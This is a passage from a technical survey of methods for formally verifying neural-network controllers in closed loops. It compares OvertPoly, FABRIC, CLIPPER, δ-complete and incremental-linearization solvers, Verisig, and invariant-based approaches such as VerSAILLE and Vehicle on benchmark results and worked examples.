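OvertPoly starts with a grid formed by OVERT's breakpoints for cos θ and the ends of the range for v. At each grid point, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the term. For a sum, it adds the bounds of the two parts. For a product, it multiplies the full ranges of the factors over each grid cell, then gives each grid point the loosest bounds from the surrounding cells.

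The bounds have to be linear between the grid points. A plane can match any three corner heights of a rectangular cell but generally not all four, so OvertPoly cuts each cell into two triangles. It uses a Delaunay triangulation, in which the circle through a triangle's corners has no other grid point inside it, so no triangle extends beyond its cell. The MILP then gets a binary variable for each triangle, and the weights work as they did for the segments.

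Multiplying ranges gives loose bounds on a product, so Akinwande and colleagues used the McCormick inequalities for the unicycle instead. Over the first five steps, this made the final set 56% smaller and increased the computation time from 20 to 24 seconds.

To cover all 50 steps, they used five unrolled blocks of ten steps each. OvertPoly proved that the car reaches its goal in 3,941 seconds, compared with 16,348 for OVERTVerify. OvertPoly's final set was about 60% larger than OVERTVerify's but still fitted inside the goal.

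Grids grow exponentially with the number of variables that a single term couples. With ten intervals per variable, a term in two variables needs 100 cells and 200 triangles, and a term in three needs 1,000 cells and up to 6,000 tetrahedra. A term in six variables needs a million cells, each split into up to 720 pieces. The binary numbering keeps the number of binary variables small, but that encoding uses separate weights for the corners of every piece, so the number of weights still grows with the number of pieces.

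On a spacecraft-like attitude benchmark with six state variables, OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit when it unrolled three steps. OvertPoly unrolled 20 steps within that limit, but its sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's at that depth.

### Working back from the goal

Working backwards from the end of a long run can also shorten the forward analysis. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) analyse the unicycle forwards for 47 steps and work backwards from the final conditions for the last three.

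The two conditions need different backward sets. To prove that the car reaches its goal, FABRIC computes a set of states from which the car is certain to be in the goal three steps later, whatever the disturbances. This set has to be an underapproximation, because the car could miss the goal from a wrongly included state. If the forward set at step 47 fits inside it, the reach condition holds. To prove that the car avoids the unsafe states, FABRIC overapproximates the set of states from which the car might enter them and shows that the forward set does not intersect this overapproximation.

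Going backwards is harder because the earlier state could initially lie anywhere in the operating region, and enclosures over such a large region are loose. FABRIC therefore computes a first box of possible earlier states, builds new enclosures on that box, and repeats until the box stops shrinking. For five backward steps of the unicycle, this gave a set more than 40 times smaller than the one from an earlier tool.

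To find the underapproximation, FABRIC samples points from the outer box and keeps those whose successors all land in the target. It then fits a candidate box among these points and ensures soundness by checking the whole box with a forward analysis.

The next table compares the times in seconds for networks of the benchmarks' standard size. Akinwande and colleagues trained these networks themselves, so the times do not apply to the competition's controllers.

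| Benchmark | Forward only, both conditions | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Attitude | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

A single forward run covers both conditions, so its time is best compared with the sum of the last two columns. By that measure, FABRIC takes about half as long on the unicycle benchmark and about twice as long on the attitude benchmark. The unicycle gain is large given that FABRIC only shortens the last unrolled block from ten steps to seven, which suggests that most of the forward-only time goes into that block.

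### CLIPPER: enclosures inside bound propagation

OVERTVerify, OvertPoly and FABRIC all use a MILP solver as their last step, while the strongest tools for verifying networks alone use bound propagation with branch and bound. In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, which adds the enclosures to this approach.

Bound propagation needs one linear function below each nonlinear operation and one above it, both valid on the whole box, but an enclosure on a grid has many linear pieces. To get a single lower function, CLIPPER picks a slope and moves a line with that slope down until it lies on or below the lower bound at every grid point. Since the bound is linear between grid points, the line is then on or below it everywhere. This works for any slope, so CLIPPER can adjust the slopes to get the best final bound, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

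For the cosine with grid points 0, π/4 and π/2, the slope −2/π gives the line 1 − 2θ/π, which is the single secant again, with its error of 0.21. If that is too loose, CLIPPER splits the grid at π/4 and finds a new line on each side, which brings the error back to 0.07. Branches replace the binary variables of the MILP, and a graphics processor can bound many branches at once.

CLIPPER treats the whole loop as one long chain of operations, so it can bound the state at step 50 in terms of the starting state and the disturbances. It uses this tighter analysis only where step-by-step analysis with boxes fails.

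It can also split the state at an intermediate step, for example by treating θ below and above some value at step 15 as separate cases. A verifier for a single network has no such intermediate states to split. With 96 branches on the unicycle, allowing these splits shrank the final set by a factor of about 1.4 compared with splitting only the starting box, but took 108 seconds instead of 86.

CLIPPER can also split neurons, but it never did so on the competition's benchmarks. Only seven of the unicycle network's 500 ReLUs were ever unstable in the first pass, so the 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states don't make this benchmark hard. Almost all of the looseness comes from the sines and products.

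### Twelve benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 instances of the 2025 ARCH competition, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes. The table gives times in seconds. A dash means the tool failed or its reachable sets were too loose, and "no" means it does not support the instance. Four of the specifications are false for the discretised systems, so the times for those cover only computing the reachable sets.

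| Instance | State variables | Specification | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | true | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | true | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 | 2.0 |
| TORA 2 | 4 | false | 0.3 | no | no | 17.3 |
| TORA 3 | 4 | false | 0.1 | no | no | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | true | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum | 2 | false | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
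| Airplane | 12 | false | 14.6 | no | no | – |
| Attitude | 6 | true | 3.5 | no | no | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | true | – | no | no | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | true | – | no | no | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | true | 865.1 | no | no | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | true | 105.5 | no | no | 7.4 |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solves ten instances, CORA eight, and the two MILP tools four each. Two other set-propagation tools, immrax and CROWN-Reach, solve seven and four. These totals include the false specifications, which cannot be proved. CLIPPER proves six instances safe, CORA five, and the MILP tools three each, so CLIPPER's lead over CORA in proofs is one instance, the attitude benchmark.

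The MILP tools do not support eight of the instances. Seven of these have controllers with sigmoid or tanh activations, but the tools' encoding accepts only ReLUs. OVERT could also enclose a tanh, but each neuron would then add its own binary variables. The eighth instance, the airplane, has a ReLU network, but its 12 state variables and six control outputs make the MILP too large. CLIPPER accepts all eight instances because it bounds each activation with lines.

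On the unicycle, CLIPPER is 50 times faster than OvertPoly and about 200 times faster than OVERTVerify. Part of the difference is due to hardware, because CLIPPER used a graphics processor, which the MILP tools cannot use. CORA is six times faster than CLIPPER.

The likely reason is the shape of the sets. CORA uses zonotopes, which are sums of line segments and can lie at any angle, while CLIPPER reports each set as a box parallel to the axes. When the car turns, the set of possible positions turns with it. The smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45 degrees has twice its area, and this enlargement can happen again at later steps. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more often. The navigation robot follows the same equations as the unicycle, and CORA is faster there too.

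CORA's sets require much more computation as the number of variables and the size of the network grow, which probably explains why CORA fails on the airplane and attitude benchmarks. No tool solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft benchmark. The spacecraft's motion is linear, so better enclosures of its dynamics would not help. It is presumably hard because of the network's 512 tanh neurons, the large starting region and a speed limit that depends on distance.

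CORA's results also depend heavily on its setup. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, it crashed on the unicycle and could not prove TORA 1, but it solved both within 14 seconds in the later test. For that test, Akinwande and colleagues took most of CORA's settings from its developers' competition scripts and let it split the starting set.

All these results are for the Euler versions of the plants. CROWN-Reach had no discrete mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to change its code, which may partly explain its low score. The 2026 competition, which had four tools, again used continuous plants, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

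The step length can determine whether a specification is true. *Closing the Loop* lists a step of 1 for TORA 1, whose state variables must stay between −2 and 2. With steps that long, the Euler formula takes the cart outside this range by the third step, whatever the network does. The tools therefore presumably certified the system with the step of 0.1 used in the OvertPoly tests.

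## Solvers that accept sine and exponential directly

OVERTVerify and OvertPoly replace every sine with an enclosure before the solver starts. Other solvers accept sin θ and eˣ in the query and approximate them during the search, as closely as the query requires. None of them can decide every such query exactly, because arithmetic with the unrestricted sine is undecidable. A δ-complete solver always stops, but it may answer a slightly loosened version of the query. Incremental linearization works on the exact query but may run out of time. Global optimisers usually return a result, but their bounds depend on rounded arithmetic.

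### Loosening the query by δ

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed loosening every constraint by a small amount δ that the user chooses. One first rewrites each constraint as an equation f = 0. An inequality g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0, where v is a new variable that cannot be negative. The loosened query, called the δ-weakening, then replaces each f = 0 by |f| ≤ δ. A δ-complete solver always stops with one of two answers:

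- "Unsatisfiable": the original query has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable": the loosened query has a solution.

For example, the query sin x ≥ 1.0001 with x between 0 and 3 has no solution, because the sine never exceeds 1. With δ = 0.001, the loosened query is sin x ≥ 0.9991, which x = π/2 satisfies, so either answer is correct under the definition. With δ = 0.00005, the loosened query is sin x ≥ 1.00005, which still has no solution, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable".

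Gao and colleagues prove that a δ-complete algorithm exists under two main conditions. Every variable must lie in a bounded interval, and every function must be computable and defined on the whole region, including its edges. A function f is computable if a program can find f(x) to any required precision from a sufficiently precise approximation of x. Sines, exponentials, sigmoids and ReLUs all qualify. The solutions of most well-behaved differential equations qualify too, so the theorem also covers continuous plants without an Euler step. Functions with jumps do not qualify, because computable functions are always continuous. If a controller switches between fixed actions, the query has to list the cases with "or".

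Suppose all the constraints f = 0 must hold together. The proof uses a grid fine enough that each f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. The algorithm computes each f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If all the computed values at some grid point are below δ/2 in absolute value, the true values are below 5δ/8, so the loosened query has a solution. Otherwise, at every grid point at least one f has a true absolute value of at least 3δ/8. That f stays above δ/8 in absolute value at every point closest to that grid point, so the original query has no solution. The algorithm never has to determine whether a value is exactly zero, which is the step that blocks exact decisions about exponentials.

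For polynomials, exponentials and sines, the problem is NP-complete if the ranges of the variables are fixed and the functions are not nested too deeply. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. With differential equations, the problem can become PSPACE-complete.

### Pruning and splitting

dReal, the solver that Gao and colleagues developed from this theory, uses interval constraint propagation. It starts with a box of possible values and removes the parts that some constraint rules out. This avoids searching a grid, which would have a trillion points with 1,000 values for each of the unicycle's four state variables. Suppose the car is at x = 9.5 with speed 1.5, θ lies between 0 and 3.1, and the query requires a next position x′ of at most 9.3. Since x′ = 9.5 + 0.3 · cos θ, cos θ must be at most −0.667. Therefore θ ≥ 2.30, and one pruning step removes about three quarters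 of the range of θ.

When pruning makes no more progress, the solver splits the box and prunes each half. If every box ends up empty, the query is unsatisfiable. If a nonempty box becomes narrower than a set width, the solver returns "δ-satisfiable" with that box as evidence. The width is small enough that no f can vary by δ or more within the box. Gao and colleagues show that the algorithm is δ-complete exactly when pruning never enlarges a box, never discards a solution, and never keeps a box that interval arithmetic already excludes.

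Interval arithmetic can be slow because it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. For θ between 0 and π/2, sin²θ and cos²θ each lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic only shows that their sum is at most 2, although it is always 1. Splitting the range into pieces reduces the error, because the bound on each piece exceeds 1 by at most the width of the piece. Sixteen equal pieces are enough to refute sin²θ + cos²θ ≥ 1.1. Refuting sin²θ + cos²θ ≥ 1.0001 takes pieces about 0.0001 wide, and with δ = 0.001 the solver may stop earlier and report "δ-satisfiable". The query sin x ≥ 1.0001 is easier in practice, since an interval for the sine never has to extend above 1. Neural networks cause the same difficulty in every layer, because many neurons share the same inputs.

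*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal as producing proofs that an interactive theorem prover can check. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the method to formulas that also contain "for every" and applies it to global optimisation and controller design.

### What a δ-satisfiable answer says about safety

If dReal returns "δ-satisfiable" for a violation query, either the system is unsafe or some change of at most δ in its equations would make it unsafe. Gao and colleagues argue that a system that such a change would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice.

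A system is robustly safe if even the loosened query has no solution. "Unsatisfiable" is then the only correct answer, so the system cannot receive a false alarm. False alarms therefore affect only systems within δ of a violation. A smaller δ leaves fewer such systems, but solving usually takes longer.

However, δ measures changes to the equations in the query, which can add up to a much larger change in the car's path. Suppose the unicycle query has a separate equation for each update of θ. Loosening each of them by 0.001 can shift the heading by 0.05 over 50 steps if the controller does not correct it, and the goal allows only 0.06. Substituting the intermediate equations into one another avoids their slack, but the resulting functions are harder to bound.

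### Incremental linearization

*Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) describes a method implemented in the SMT solver MathSAT. The method first treats the sine as an unknown function constrained only by a few linear facts, such as −1 ≤ sin θ ≤ 1 and sin θ < θ for positive θ. It treats products of variables in the same way. A solver for linear arithmetic then looks for a solution. If there is none, the original query has none either. If there is one, MathSAT compares its value for the sine with the true value and, if they differ, adds a linear constraint that excludes the incorrect value.

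Consider the query sin θ ≥ 0.5 · θ + 0.4 for θ between 0 and π/2. The initial facts allow θ = 1 with a sine of 0.95, but the sine of 1 is actually about 0.841. The curve is concave here and the proposed value lies above it, so MathSAT adds the tangent at θ = 1:

sin θ ≤ 0.301 + 0.540 · θ.

Together with the query, this requires θ to be at least 2.4. But the sine is at most 1, so the query also requires θ to be at most 1.2. MathSAT therefore proves the query unsatisfiable after adding a single line. If the proposed value had been below the curve, MathSAT would have added two secants instead. OVERT uses the same kinds of lines but places them over the whole range in advance, while MathSAT adds them only where a proposed solution is wrong.

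The choice between a tangent and a secant depends on which way the sine bends at θ, which in turn depends on how θ compares with multiples of π. Because π is irrational, MathSAT represents it by a variable between 333/106 and 355/113 and tightens these bounds when necessary. It shifts larger angles into the range from −π to π, so lines added for one turn of the car also apply to the others.

Confirming a violation is harder than refuting one. The sine of a nonzero fraction is irrational, so a solver that calculates with fractions can't represent it exactly. MathSAT computes a small interval around the true sine and checks whether the query holds for every value in it. If so, a solution exists. The check fails if the query holds for the true sine but not for values very close to it. MathSAT then tries again with higher precision. This may never succeed, so the user sets a limit, after which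 MathSAT stops without an answer.

Cimatti and colleagues compared MathSAT with dReal on 2,512 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| Source of the queries | Number | Proved unsatisfiable by MathSAT | Proved unsatisfiable by dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretised hybrid systems, unrolled over several steps | 887 | 553 | 392 |
| Mathematical theorems | 681 | 210 | 285 |
| dReal's own examples | 944 | 68 | 102 |

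MathSAT did better on the first group, which is closest to a control loop, and dReal did better on the other two. MathSAT also confirmed 75 real solutions, while dReal confirmed none. All the mathematical queries are unsatisfiable, but dReal returned "δ-satisfiable" for 316 of them. In many runs, it also printed a message that it had reached the limit of its numerical precision, so even the weaker δ-satisfiable result was in doubt.

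The SMT solver cvc5 also uses incremental linearization. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) describes a newer design that adds polynomial facts instead of linear ones and leaves products to an exact polynomial solver. Near a peak of the sine, for example, it can use the bound sin θ ≥ 1 − u²/2, where u is the distance from the peak. At u = 0.5, the bound is less than 0.003 below the sine.

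The design also borrows the tolerance δ, but applies it only to constraints that contain a sine or an exponential, so the equations of a ReLU network would stay exact. The user can fix δ and accept "δ-satisfiable" as an answer. Otherwise, whenever the solver would have given that answer, it halves δ and restarts, keeping the facts it has learned. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues built a prototype into the solver Yices2. It outperformed MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal on both the satisfiable and the unsatisfiable queries in the same set of 2,512.

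### Global nonlinear optimisation

To use Gurobi, SCIP or BARON, one states the question as an optimisation problem. For the round obstacle of radius 1, one minimises x² + y² − 1 over all states the car can reach at step t. If the solver proves a lower bound above zero, the car misses the obstacle at that step. To get such bounds, these solvers relax products with the McCormick inequalities and curves with tangents and secants. They branch on real variables, such as θ or v, and on the 0/1 variables of the ReLUs, so one search covers both the network and the plant.

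Their support for trigonometric functions varies. SCIP accepts sines and cosines. Gurobi has accepted them since 2019, but at first it replaced each curve with a fixed piecewise-linear approximation. This approximation could exclude solutions of the original query, so an "infeasible" result did not prove that the query had none. Version 11 (2023) added a mode that refines the approximation during the search, and version 12 (2024) accepts whole expressions such as v · cos θ. BARON handles exponentials, logarithms and powers, but its manual long excluded trigonometric functions.

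By default, Gurobi and SCIP accept a point as a solution if it violates each constraint by no more than about 10⁻⁶. A counterexample they report therefore resembles a "δ-satisfiable" answer. The point can also be much further than 10⁻⁶ from a true solution. For example, x² ≤ 0 holds only at x = 0, but x = 0.001 violates it by 10⁻⁶.

Gurobi also stops by default once the best value it has found and its proven bound differ by less than 0.01 percent. This is harmless if the safety claim relies on the bound and the margin is large. If the best value is slightly above zero and the bound slightly below, safety remains unproved.

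Rounding is the more serious problem for a safety proof. Interval solvers such as iSAT3 round every interval outwards, so rounding cannot remove a real solution. Global optimisers mostly use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so they can miss a violation just as MILP solvers can. SCIP has an exact mode that avoids this problem, but it only works for MILPs.

### Results on networks

An early test on a neural network used iSAT3, which combines interval pruning with a search over true/false choices. In 2015, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues applied it to a cart that must balance a pole while moving along a rail (*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*). A sigmoid network with two hidden layers chose the force on the cart every 20 milliseconds. The equations of motion contained sines and cosines, and the simulation divided each step into ten smaller ones, which produced more than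 400 constraints per step.

With this direct encoding, iSAT3 could solve at most three steps within the 900-second limit. The encoding made every intermediate result a separate variable, and the solver updated many of these repeatedly. Scheibler and colleagues then added special routines that computed the network and the plant each as a single function, so the solver had to handle only the four state variables and the force at each step.

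| Query | Steps | Direct encoding | Special routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which states can the system reach? | 3 | 660 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Which states can the system reach? | 500 | Out of memory | 75 seconds |
| Can the system reach a given set? | 2 | 78 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Can the system reach a given set? | 10 | Out of time | 1.7 seconds |

The 500 steps cover ten seconds of motion, the same duration as the unicycle benchmark. iSAT3 needed 1,024-bit numbers instead of the usual 64-bit ones to keep the intervals tight enough to be useful over that many steps. The second query is harder because the solver has to reason backwards from the network's output to its input, through nested exponentials. iSAT3 may also return only a "candidate solution", a box in which each constraint can hold on its own, though perhaps not all at the same point. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that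 the method could still handle only very basic safety properties.

Later solvers still have this difficulty. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT timed out on both the original cruise-control network of Teuber and colleagues and the retrained version. The queries contained only polynomials, so sines and exponentials cannot explain the failures. On the original network, Teuber and colleagues also tried an existing technique that replaces the polynomial conditions with boxes, so that the solver Z3 has to handle only linear arithmetic, but Z3 had not finished after 50 hours. The main obstacle for general SMT solvers therefore seems to be the network's many on/off cases.

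### Verisig: the network as a differential equation

Sigmoid networks have no on/off cases, and Ivanov and colleagues found a way to remove their exponentials too. Verisig, their tool, uses the fact that the derivative of the sigmoid is σ · (1 − σ). Let z be the input of a neuron, and let g(t) = σ(t · z) for an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1. Then

g(0) = 0.5 and dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g),

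and at t = 1 the value of g is σ(z), the neuron's output. With z = 2, for instance, g rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The right-hand side of the equation is quadratic in g and contains no exponential. The tanh function satisfies a similar equation.

Verisig applies this to a whole layer at once. It gives every neuron two variables, g for its output and z for its input. When t reaches 1, Verisig uses the outputs to compute the inputs of the next layer, sets every g back to 0.5 and restarts the clock. The result is a hybrid system, which follows differential equations within each mode and jumps between modes. Each layer has its own mode. The plant is also a hybrid system, so an existing reachability tool can analyze the combined system.

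Ivanov and colleagues used Flow\*, which encloses the reachable set in polynomials plus an error interval. They also considered dReach, which gives δ-complete answers for hybrid systems, but it did not scale beyond a few dozen variables.

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard learning problem in which an underpowered car has to roll back and forth to get up a hill. The car's dynamics contain a cosine, and the network had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They divided this range into 13 parts and proved the claim for 12 of them in a total of about three hours. In the remaining part, they found a real counterexample, a start at −0.6 that earned a reward of 88.

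In the second test, a quadrotor had to stay within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 steps. Its network had two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and chose among eight actions, so Verisig had to follow every sequence of choices possible from each of the 16 parts of the starting region. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stayed within the limit for all 16 parts, taking between 11 and 59 minutes for each.

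Ivanov and colleagues also measured how long it takes to bound the output of a single network call, without the plant, for networks of up to ten layers with 128 neurons each. They compared Verisig with a MILP in Gurobi that used about 100 linear pieces per sigmoid. The MILP was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. The MILP's running time was also less predictable, and in one series nine layers took much less time than eight.

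### Choosing between the designs

The next table compares the designs. Its last column gives results for networks. These tests used different queries, hardware and time limits.

| Design | Functions accepted | If it reports "safe" | Otherwise | Network results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSAT3 | Polynomials, exponentials, sines | No violation exists | A box that may contain a violation | Two hidden sigmoid layers, up to 500 steps with special routines |
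| dReal | Computable functions, including solutions of differential equations | No violation exists | A violation of the loosened query | No answer on 256 ReLUs |
| MathSAT, cvc5 | Polynomials, exponentials, sines | No violation exists | A real violation or no answer | No answer on 256 ReLUs |
| Gurobi, SCIP, BARON | Polynomials and exponentials; sines depend on the solver and version | No violation exists, barring rounding errors | A violation within the tolerances, or no answer | Gurobi only: single calls of sigmoid networks, with piecewise-linear approximations |
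| Verisig with Flow\* | Sigmoid and tanh networks with a hybrid-system plant | No violation exists | The computed set is too loose, or a violation exists | Two layers of 20 neurons in a loop; ten layers of 128 for a single call |

For small sigmoid or tanh controllers, Verisig has the best evidence here of proving properties of the complete control loop. For ReLU controllers, it makes more sense to handle the network outside the general solver. Mosaic already does this for polynomial conditions by giving the SMT solver only pieces on which the network is linear. Replacing its polynomial solver with dReal or the Yices2 prototype could extend the method to sines. With dReal, however, the method would no longer be complete, because dReal might only return "δ-satisfiable" for some pieces.

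## Invariants that give safety for all time

A proof that covers 50 steps of the loop does not cover step 51. Cars need a guarantee that holds however long the trip is, and an inductive invariant can provide one. An inductive invariant is a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and cannot be left once the system is inside it. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) gives three conditions for such a set. Negating each condition produces a query for a solver. In the table, R is the proposed set, I is the set of starting states and A is the set of unsafe states.

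| Condition | Meaning | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Every starting state is in R | s in I, s not in R |
| Step | One turn of the loop from R ends in R | s in R, s′ = s + (F(s) + B·u(s) + ε) · Δt, ε in E, s′ not in R |
| Safety | R contains no unsafe state | s in R, s in A |

If all three queries are unsatisfiable, the system is safe forever, because it starts in R and every step keeps it there. Only the step query involves the network, and it contains one copy of it, while the unicycle's full query contains 50. The unsafe set must be fixed over time, so the state has to include the position of any moving obstacle.

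A system can be safe even if R violates the step condition, because the system may never reach the state where the violation occurs, or R may be a poor choice. For example, the set of all safe states always meets the safety condition but usually fails the step condition. It can include a car that is one metre from a wall at 20 m/s, which has not crashed yet but will crash whatever the controller does. Zhou and Tripakis note that finding invariants automatically is undecidable in general, so most methods check a candidate proposed by an engineer or a learning algorithm.

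### A car that has to brake

Suppose a car closes on an obstacle at speed v and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs v/5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/10 metres. At 20 m/s that is 40 metres. The largest invariant is therefore the set of states with

gap ≥ v²/10,

since a car with a smaller gap will crash even if it brakes fully. A car exactly on the edge of this set stays on the edge while it brakes. Its gap shrinks at the rate v, and v²/10 shrinks at the rate (2v/10) · 5, which is also v.

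The squared speed makes the step query polynomial. A linear verifier needs a set with straight edges, such as gap ≥ 2v. For speeds up to 20 m/s, every state in this set is safe because 2v is at least v²/10, but the set is not invariant. A car that starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres and brakes fully for one second has a speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 22.5 metres. It can still stop in time, but it has left the set, which requires a gap of at least 30 metres at that speed. Retraining the network would not help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

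To see which straight edges do work, suppose that the required gap rises with slope m as the speed rises. During a short time dt of full braking, the speed falls by 5 · dt, so the required gap falls by 5m · dt. The actual gap falls by v · dt. The car stays in the set only if 5m ≥ v, so

m ≥ v/5.

The line 2v is steep enough only up to 10 m/s. A single line that works up to 20 m/s needs slope 4, which requires a gap of 80 metres at top speed.

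Several pieces do better. Divide the speeds from 0 to 20 m/s into n equal pieces. The top speed of piece k is 20k/n, so its slope must be at least 4k/n. Since the piece is 20/n wide, it adds 80k/n² metres to the required gap. Adding up all n pieces gives

(80/n²) · (1 + 2 + … + n) = 40(1 + 1/n) metres.

| Pieces | Slopes | Gap required at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80 m |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 60 m |
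| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50 m |
| 8 | 0.5, 1, …, 4 | 45 m |
| Exact curve | v/5 | 40 m |

Pieces of unequal width would require an even larger gap. The excess of 40/n metres shrinks slowly as n grows. If we only needed to bound v²/10 from above, as in an enclosure, n secants would be off by at most 10/n² metres, or 0.625 metres for four pieces. The invariant with four pieces is off by 10 metres because its edge has to match the slope of the curve as well as its height.

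In return, the solver's task becomes linear. If the acceleration a is constant over a step, the next gap is gap − v · Δt − a · Δt²/2, which is linear in the gap, v and a. A state is in the set if it satisfies all n linear inequalities, and it leaves the set by violating at least one of them. A MILP solver can therefore check the step condition exactly for a ReLU network.

A piecewise-linear invariant restricts the controller and the starting states more than the exact invariant does. Suppose the network chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, the exact invariant allows the car to keep its speed for one more step if the gap is at least 42 metres, but an invariant with four linear pieces requires 52 metres. A network that starts to brake at 45 metres is therefore safe but fails the linear check. A car that starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres is outside the linear invariant if it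 has fewer than eight pieces.

Even the exact set is not invariant if the query uses forward Euler integration. The Euler formula holds speed constant within each step, so each step of full braking shrinks the gap by 2.5 · Δt² metres more than it would for the real car. Requiring gap ≥ v²/10 + v · Δt/2 corrects for this. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the correction adds one metre to the required gap at 20 m/s.

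### VerSAILLE: checking the network against a control envelope

One way to keep the exact quadratic invariant is to prove everything about the car's motion before any network is involved. Teuber and colleagues call their version of this method VerSAILLE. It uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine assignments, tests, free choices and loops with differential equations. The method has four steps:

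1. Describe the loop with a control envelope, the rule that lists the safe actions, in place of the network.
2. Prove in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that no choice the envelope allows ever leads to a crash. This proof uses an invariant.
3. Turn the envelope into a formula that tests whether an action is allowed in a given state. An existing method called ModelPlex does this automatically.
4. Ask a solver for a state in the invariant in which the network's action fails the test.

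If no such state exists, the network only does what the envelope allows, so the safety proof also applies to it. Teuber and colleagues prove this by describing the network as a program in the same logic.

For the braking car with a decision at least every 0.1 seconds, the invariant is a positive gap of at least v²/10. The envelope has three options:

- Full braking is always allowed.
- Keeping the speed constant is allowed if gap − 0.1 · v > v²/10.
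- Any other acceleration a within the car's limits is allowed if gap − 0.1 · v − 0.005 · a > (v + 0.1 · a)²/10.

The last option has a further condition that applies if the car stops closing in before the 0.1 seconds are over. The gap is then smallest at that moment rather than at the end, so the distance covered by that moment must also be less than the gap at the start of the 0.1 seconds.

The query in step 4 contains the invariant, the envelope's conditions and one call to the network. It contains no equations of motion, so it has no Euler error. Its conditions are still polynomial, which is why Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic. Retraining the network requires repeating only step 4.

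N³V took 124 seconds to prove the retrained cruise-control network safe for all time from nearly all states. Four tools that compute reachable sets did much worse on the same network. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR proved nothing, and NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, starting from 0.009% of the states.

Teuber and colleagues also tried to check the invariant with NNV, which accepts only linear sets. They had to shrink the starting set, because extending it beyond the curve would have included states from which a crash is unavoidable. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" even the original network, which has known violations. The shrunken set left out the states near the edge, where a wrong action does the most harm.

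VerSAILLE requires someone to write the envelope and prove it safe. If the engineer restricts the query to values the network was trained on, such as gaps up to 100, the proof covers a run only while the run stays in that range.

### Vehicle: a proof for every controller that meets a condition

VerSAILLE requires the solver to check polynomial conditions. For some systems, such as the crosswind car, a linear condition is enough. Daggitt and colleagues use a condition on the network to split the safety claim into two parts. A network solver proves that the network meets the condition, and a theorem prover proves that any function meeting it keeps the car on the road.

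According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, the road is 6 metres wide, so the car's position y must stay between −3 and 3. Let v be its sideways velocity and w the wind. In each step, the wind shifts by some d between −1 and 1, and the state changes as follows:

- w′ = w + d
- y′ = y + v + w′
- v′ = v + u(p, q)

Here p is the new sensor reading and q the previous one, each within 0.25 of the position at its own time. The network has to meet the condition from the car's earlier query: for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

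|u(p, q) + 2p − q| < 1.25.

The sum y + v + w is where the car would be after the next step if the wind did not shift. A suitable invariant is that this sum lies strictly between −2 and 2, and that the car is on the road. A car at rest in the middle of the road in still air satisfies it. To prove the step condition, one has to show two things:

- *The car stays on the road.* Its new position is y + v + w + d. The sum of the first three terms is below 2 in absolute value and d is at most 1, so y′ is between −3 and 3. Both readings are then between −3.25 and 3.25, and the network's condition applies.
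- *The sum stays between −2 and 2.* The new sum is y′ + v′ + w′. Since v + w′ = y′ − y, it equals u(p, q) + 2y′ − y. Replacing the positions by the readings changes this by at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The new sum is therefore below 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 in absolute value.

The limit of 1.25 is what remains of the 3 metres on each side after subtracting 1 for the wind and 0.75 for the sensor. If the sensor could be off by 2/3 or more, nothing would remain, and this argument would fail for every controller. With the actual sensor, the linear controller u = q − 2p meets the condition with 1.25 to spare, so it is enough for the network's output to stay within 1.25 of the linear controller's.

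A linear invariant works here because the model does not limit how much the network can change the velocity in one step. The braking car has such a limit, which produces the term v²/10.

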